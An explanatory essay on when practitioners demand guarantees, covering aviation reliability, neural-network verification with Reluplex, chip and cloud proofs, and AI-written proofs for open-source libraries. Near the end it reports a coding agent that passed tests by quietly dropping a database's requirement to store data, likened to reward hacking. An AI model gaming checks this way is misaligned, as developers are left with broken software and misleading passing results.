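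Developers who use agents do want some kinds of assurance. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give an agent more autonomy, most wanted it to complete its work reliably, and more than half of the responses also called for agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible changes. A limit on actions can be a guarantee even when the agent is unreliable. If the operating system blocks an agent from writing outside one folder, and the block works, the agent can't damage files elsewhere. Nobody has to prove that the agent's code is correct, and the developer can restore the folder from a backup.

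## When do practitioners insist on a guarantee?

Practitioners are least willing to accept an ordinary error rate when a failure can kill people (such as in an aircraft collision), when an opponent is searching for inputs that cause a failure, or when a system repeats an operation so often that even very rare faults keep occurring. Even then, they don't always ask for soundness. They may ask for an error rate too low for any test to confirm, and so look for proofs or other evidence.

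### Failure rates too low to test

For large airliners, European and US regulators expect a failure that could destroy the aircraft to happen less often than about once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). For failures that could kill or seriously injure a few people, the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that no practical amount of testing can show that software is this reliable.

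One example is a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. Such a system should run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. Testers can shorten the wait by running several copies at once.

| Copies under test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

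One failure would also be weak evidence about the rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure per 10 billion hours takes 30 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli noted that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Testers normally repair each fault they find, which lowers the failure rate, but reaching the required rate this way can take far too long. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli used, a program at first failed on 98% of its inputs, and removing five more faults cut this to 0.08%. On average, each repair reduced the failure rate by about three quarters. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required rate. At ten inputs a second, testing would take about 340,000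 years to reveal the last of these.

Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, and their failures were unrelated, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But different programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Measuring how often the versions fail together would take about as long as testing a single program against the same target.

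Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try an input every tenth of a second, the expected test takes only 1.3 years. A flight-control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so the exception does not cover it. Ashmore (2014) was more favourable in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where it is possible, developers who merely follow a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the levels of reliability one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

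Aviation authorities therefore don't ask developers to measure a failure rate for software. Under DO-178C, the usual standard, developers must document requirements, review code and test it, and they must do more of this when the consequences of a failure are more serious. A supplement lets them replace some tests with formal proofs, so even in aviation a proof is one of several accepted forms of evidence. The approach assumes that engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement, which they can't do for the individual weights of a neural network.

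### How Reluplex checked a collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft to choose one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about the limited memory of certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes.

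*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) set out to prove properties of prototype ACAS Xu networks for every input in a given range. Earlier certification work had relied partly on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if a system handled all of them correctly, this would only put its error rate on similar encounters below about one in 500,000. The system could still give bad advice for some inputs between the tested points.

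Each network has 300 ReLU units, which compute max(0, x). A unit is "active" when it passes on a positive number unchanged and "inactive" when it replaces a negative one with zero. If we know which units are active, the network reduces to linear equations, and an established algorithm, the simplex method, can decide whether any input breaks the property. However, 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive, far too many to try one by one.

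A tiny network shows how a verifier can avoid most of them. Its input x may be anything from −1 to 1, and its two units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output is the sum of the two. To prove that the output never reaches 1.5, the verifier looks for an input that makes it do so:

1. Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. This does not exclude 1.5.
2. Suppose the first unit is active, so x is at least 0. Then −x is at most 0, the second unit outputs zero, and the sum is x, which is at most 1.
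3. Suppose the first unit is inactive, so x is at most 0. Then the sum is −x, which is again at most 1.

Neither case allows an output of 1.5, so no such input exists. Splitting one unit into two cases was enough to settle the other unit too.

Reluplex puts off this kind of split. It starts with trial values that may break some of the ReLU rules, then repairs them one at a time with an extended form of the simplex method. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing that unit five times. Meanwhile, it keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take. In the ACAS Xu networks, after about 10% of the units were split, the rest often didn't need splitting.

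Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including the following. Some applied to only one network.

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the right side of a threshold | Proved for 41 networks; ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 | 23 hours |
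| In certain encounters with the intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Ran out of time on 1 network | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is the same again or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

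The engineers accepted the 35 failures of the second property because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which meant the specification was stricter than it needed to be. The failure in the last row was a real disagreement with the original table, and they planned to remove it by retraining the network.

The proofs cover only the chosen ranges of inputs, so a network may still give bad advice elsewhere. They also cover only the advice, not whether an aircraft that follows it will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work. The answer depends on how both aircraft move and, in practice, on the sensors too.

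The verifier was not fully sound either. Katz and colleagues proved that their method is sound and complete with exact arithmetic, but to save time their program used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result. The program measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrected the calculation if the error grew too large. Katz and colleagues state that these checks and corrections increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee them.

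### How large a network can be verified?

Verifiers have improved a good deal since 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits for each layer, as in the first step of the example above. When those limits are too loose, it splits the problem into cases and works on them using graphics processors.

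One of the competition's benchmarks uses VGGNet16, an image classifier that in its standard form has about 138 million parameters, and another uses a small image transformer. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the range of inputs matters at least as much. Katz and colleagues tested whether small changes to an input could alter an ACAS Xu network's advice. For one input, proving that changes of up to 0.01 could not do so took six seconds, and proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours. Image benchmarks typically involve a similar check, on one picture at a time, of whether a small change to its pixels can change its label. A proof that it cannot covers that picture and its near copies, but does not establish that the label was right or that the network will recognise a new picture.

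No single size limit separates the networks that can be verified from those that can't. A small controller with a few inputs may have a useful specification that covers every situation it will meet. For a large language model, nobody can write down which answers are correct for every prompt, and faster verification would not solve that problem.

The competition's rules penalize unsoundness heavily. A correct verdict earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and no verdict scores zero. Under these scores, Chow's rule for weighing mistakes against abstentions implies that a tool should answer only when its verdict is at least about 94% likely to be correct.

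Rounding still causes trouble because a verifier usually assumes exact arithmetic, while the real network runs in floating-point arithmetic. The two may give different results for an input close to the boundary between right and wrong. In earlier years the judges allowed a small tolerance, so, as Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could prove a property, another could submit a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the original specification exactly. If its output fits only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result can't be used to penalise a rival that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the reference calculation is itself rounded.

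### Aviation rules for machine learning

In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed its first detailed requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. The agency's earlier guidance asks developers to define the conditions in which a network will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and monitor the network for inputs outside them.

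The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety proposes starting with uses in which a failure would do little harm. It also separates systems that finish learning before they enter service, as the ACAS Xu networks did, from those that continue to learn while in use. Neither document requires a proof like Reluplex's. As with conventional software, the authorities mainly ask for evidence of careful development, and a proof can supply part of that evidence.

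### Why chip, cloud and cryptography firms paid for proofs

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong, because five entries were missing from a table in the chip. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would be wrong, and that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years.

Almost any machine-learning developer would be happy with that error rate. But a program doing a million divisions a second would reach nine billion in two and a half hours, and Intel had sold the chip to millions of people. The company first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed one. After protests, it offered them to everybody and set aside $475 million for the cost.

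Chip makers have unusually good reasons to prove their designs correct. They can't easily repair a circuit after selling it, and the specification of an operation like division is short and exact. Intel invested heavily in formal verification after the Pentium division flaw. In 2009 Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported that proofs had become the main way to check the part of the Core i7 processor that carries out calculations, replacing the usual simulated tests before manufacture.

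Rare faults also matter to cloud companies because their services handle so many requests. If a storage service handles 100 million requests a second, a fault that affects one request in a billion will occur every ten seconds on average. In 2015 Chris Newcombe and colleagues at Amazon Web Services described how their engineers wrote precise models of their designs and used a program to explore the possible sequences of events. In the design of DynamoDB, a database service, the program found a fault that could lose data. The shortest sequence that led to the fault had 35 steps, and reviews and extensive testing had missed it. This method checks a simplified design and does not prove that the running code is correct, but the company still found it worth using.

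Cryptographic software has to withstand attackers who choose their inputs, so the average error rate over ordinary inputs is almost irrelevant to its security. The code is also fairly small, many programs depend on it, and mathematicians have already defined what it should compute. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers are verifying parts of SymCrypt, the company's cryptographic library. A tool translates the code into a form that Lean can analyse, AI helps write the proofs, and experts remain responsible for the important specifications and assumptions.

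### Proofs about 123 open-source libraries

Until recently, proofs about real programs took too much work for most developers. A standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, written in about 8,700 lines of C. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, note that its machine-checked proof took years of expert work. The team behind the proof estimated the effort at about 20 person-years, including the tools they had to build.

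Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs in a joint project with the company Theorem. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, so each already had at least one fuzz test, a short program that passes an input to the library and fails if something goes wrong.

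*Pre-QED* (2026) describes how the project turned these tests into specifications. A compiler translates the library and its fuzz test into instructions for a RISC-V processor. Software then combines those instructions with a formal description of the processor and of Linux, and adds the requirement that the program never crashes. This produces a precise statement that the fuzz test passes on every permitted input. No person or language model writes any part of the statement, which removes a common source of mistakes. Claude then writes a proof, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checks it.

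The proof is about machine code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. It also covers the supporting code inside the program, the kind of code where kirancodes found a memory error beneath a program verified in Lean.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 fuzz tests and every input smaller than 64 megabytes. They show that the program will exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. They assume the program runs on its own as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a processor and operating system that behave as described.

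OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a much higher figure, a billion lines, for the Rocq that Claude wrote for the project. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or some 33 lines of proof per instruction. Confidence in the result depends on the kernel and on the descriptions of the processor and Linux.

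Claude found hundreds of bugs along the way and wrote fixes for them. *Pre-QED* notes that some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. One bug in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, let certain inputs overflow a block of memory. These libraries had already undergone extensive automatic testing, so the bugs are good evidence that the proofs added something beyond it.

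Some of the attempts failed. Anthropic published the specifications for targets it could not prove, along with the proofs for targets whose code had needed no changes, and invited others to check the work.

The guarantee is also narrower than "123 verified libraries" suggests. If an image library's fuzz test opens pictures but never resizes them, the proof doesn't cover the resizing code. A library that did nothing would also pass, because the specification covers crashes, not correct results. *Pre-QED* proposes broader tests that model every legal way of using a library, and offers them for 29 libraries as open challenges. In a separate part of the project, OpenNET reports, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to its published standard. This result is much stronger, but it required a standard to compare the code with.

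EconoTimes reported that the whole project took a few weeks. For comparison, Anthropic reported that its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took just under two weeks and about six billion output tokens. That is roughly 460 tokens for each of the 13 million finished lines, so most of the output was probably planning, failed attempts and revision. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the output would cost about $150,000. This is only a rough guide to the price of a large proof, because the two projects proved very different things.

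### Does demand rise as proofs get cheaper?

A fall in price can increase the use of proofs even if nobody's attitude to risk changes. Suppose a fault in a company's payment software has a 2% chance each year of costing it $1 million. A proof that removed this risk would be worth $20,000 a year. The company would sensibly refuse to pay $500,000 for the proof but agree to pay $5,000, so its refusal at the higher price would not show that it was indifferent to correctness.

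AI has also made guarantees more valuable, because attackers can use it too. Anthropic argues that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so the standard defences are no longer enough. In the payment example, if AI raised the yearly chance of a loss from 2% to 10%, the proof would be worth $100,000 a year. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells the models that write the proofs, but the conclusion is plausible, given how many bugs turned up in well-tested libraries.

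Keles believes AI has made formal verification mainstream, citing a sharp rise in the number of start-ups and well-known developers of coding tools who now discuss it. This shows that suppliers and investors expect demand, but it is weaker evidence that customers will pay. For instance, an AI company and a verification company started the project on 123 libraries, so it is little evidence of what the libraries' maintainers would have bought. Keles is also wary of the label "formally verified", because people use it to mean very different things and verified systems still have bugs.

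Some of the new interest is in finding bugs, which doesn't require a guarantee. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked the model Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, in which a program goes wrong because events happen in an unexpected order.

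Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome the result but point out that it does not prove the toolkit correct, because the model wrote its own description of the code, and such descriptions can be inaccurate. In one benchmark, leading models' descriptions of real systems were almost always well formed but matched the code only about 46% of the time. When a team asked Claude to describe how one program keeps copies of data consistent, it essentially reproduced the specification from a well-known research paper, which had little to do with that program.

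This matters less for Cherny's purpose, because a programmer can confirm each bug in the real code. If the description is faulty, the programmer wastes some time or misses some bugs, as happened with Coverity's unsound analyser. Someone who wants to rely on there being no further bugs needs a dependable link between the description and the code, such as the mechanical translation in the project on 123 libraries.

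Coding agents may give ordinary developers a reason to want that stronger assurance. Lorica describes an agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data. The new version was useless, but it passed its tests. No attacker was involved. The agent had found a gap in the tests, as a model may do when it is rewarded for passing an imperfect check. A proof would have blocked the change only if somebody had specified that stored data must remain available.

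Lorica's other example is lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. The agents then made it faster, and could keep a change only if Lean still accepted the proof that decompression restores the original data. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, while a program written in Rust took 5.77 seconds. Other libraries were faster still, and lean-zip used more memory. Leo de Moura, who created Lean and now works at Amazon Web Services, told Lorica that proofs let AI attempt optimisations that engineers might otherwise hesitate to make. Speed was part of the guarantee's appeal here, as it was when Google adopted sound types for Dart.
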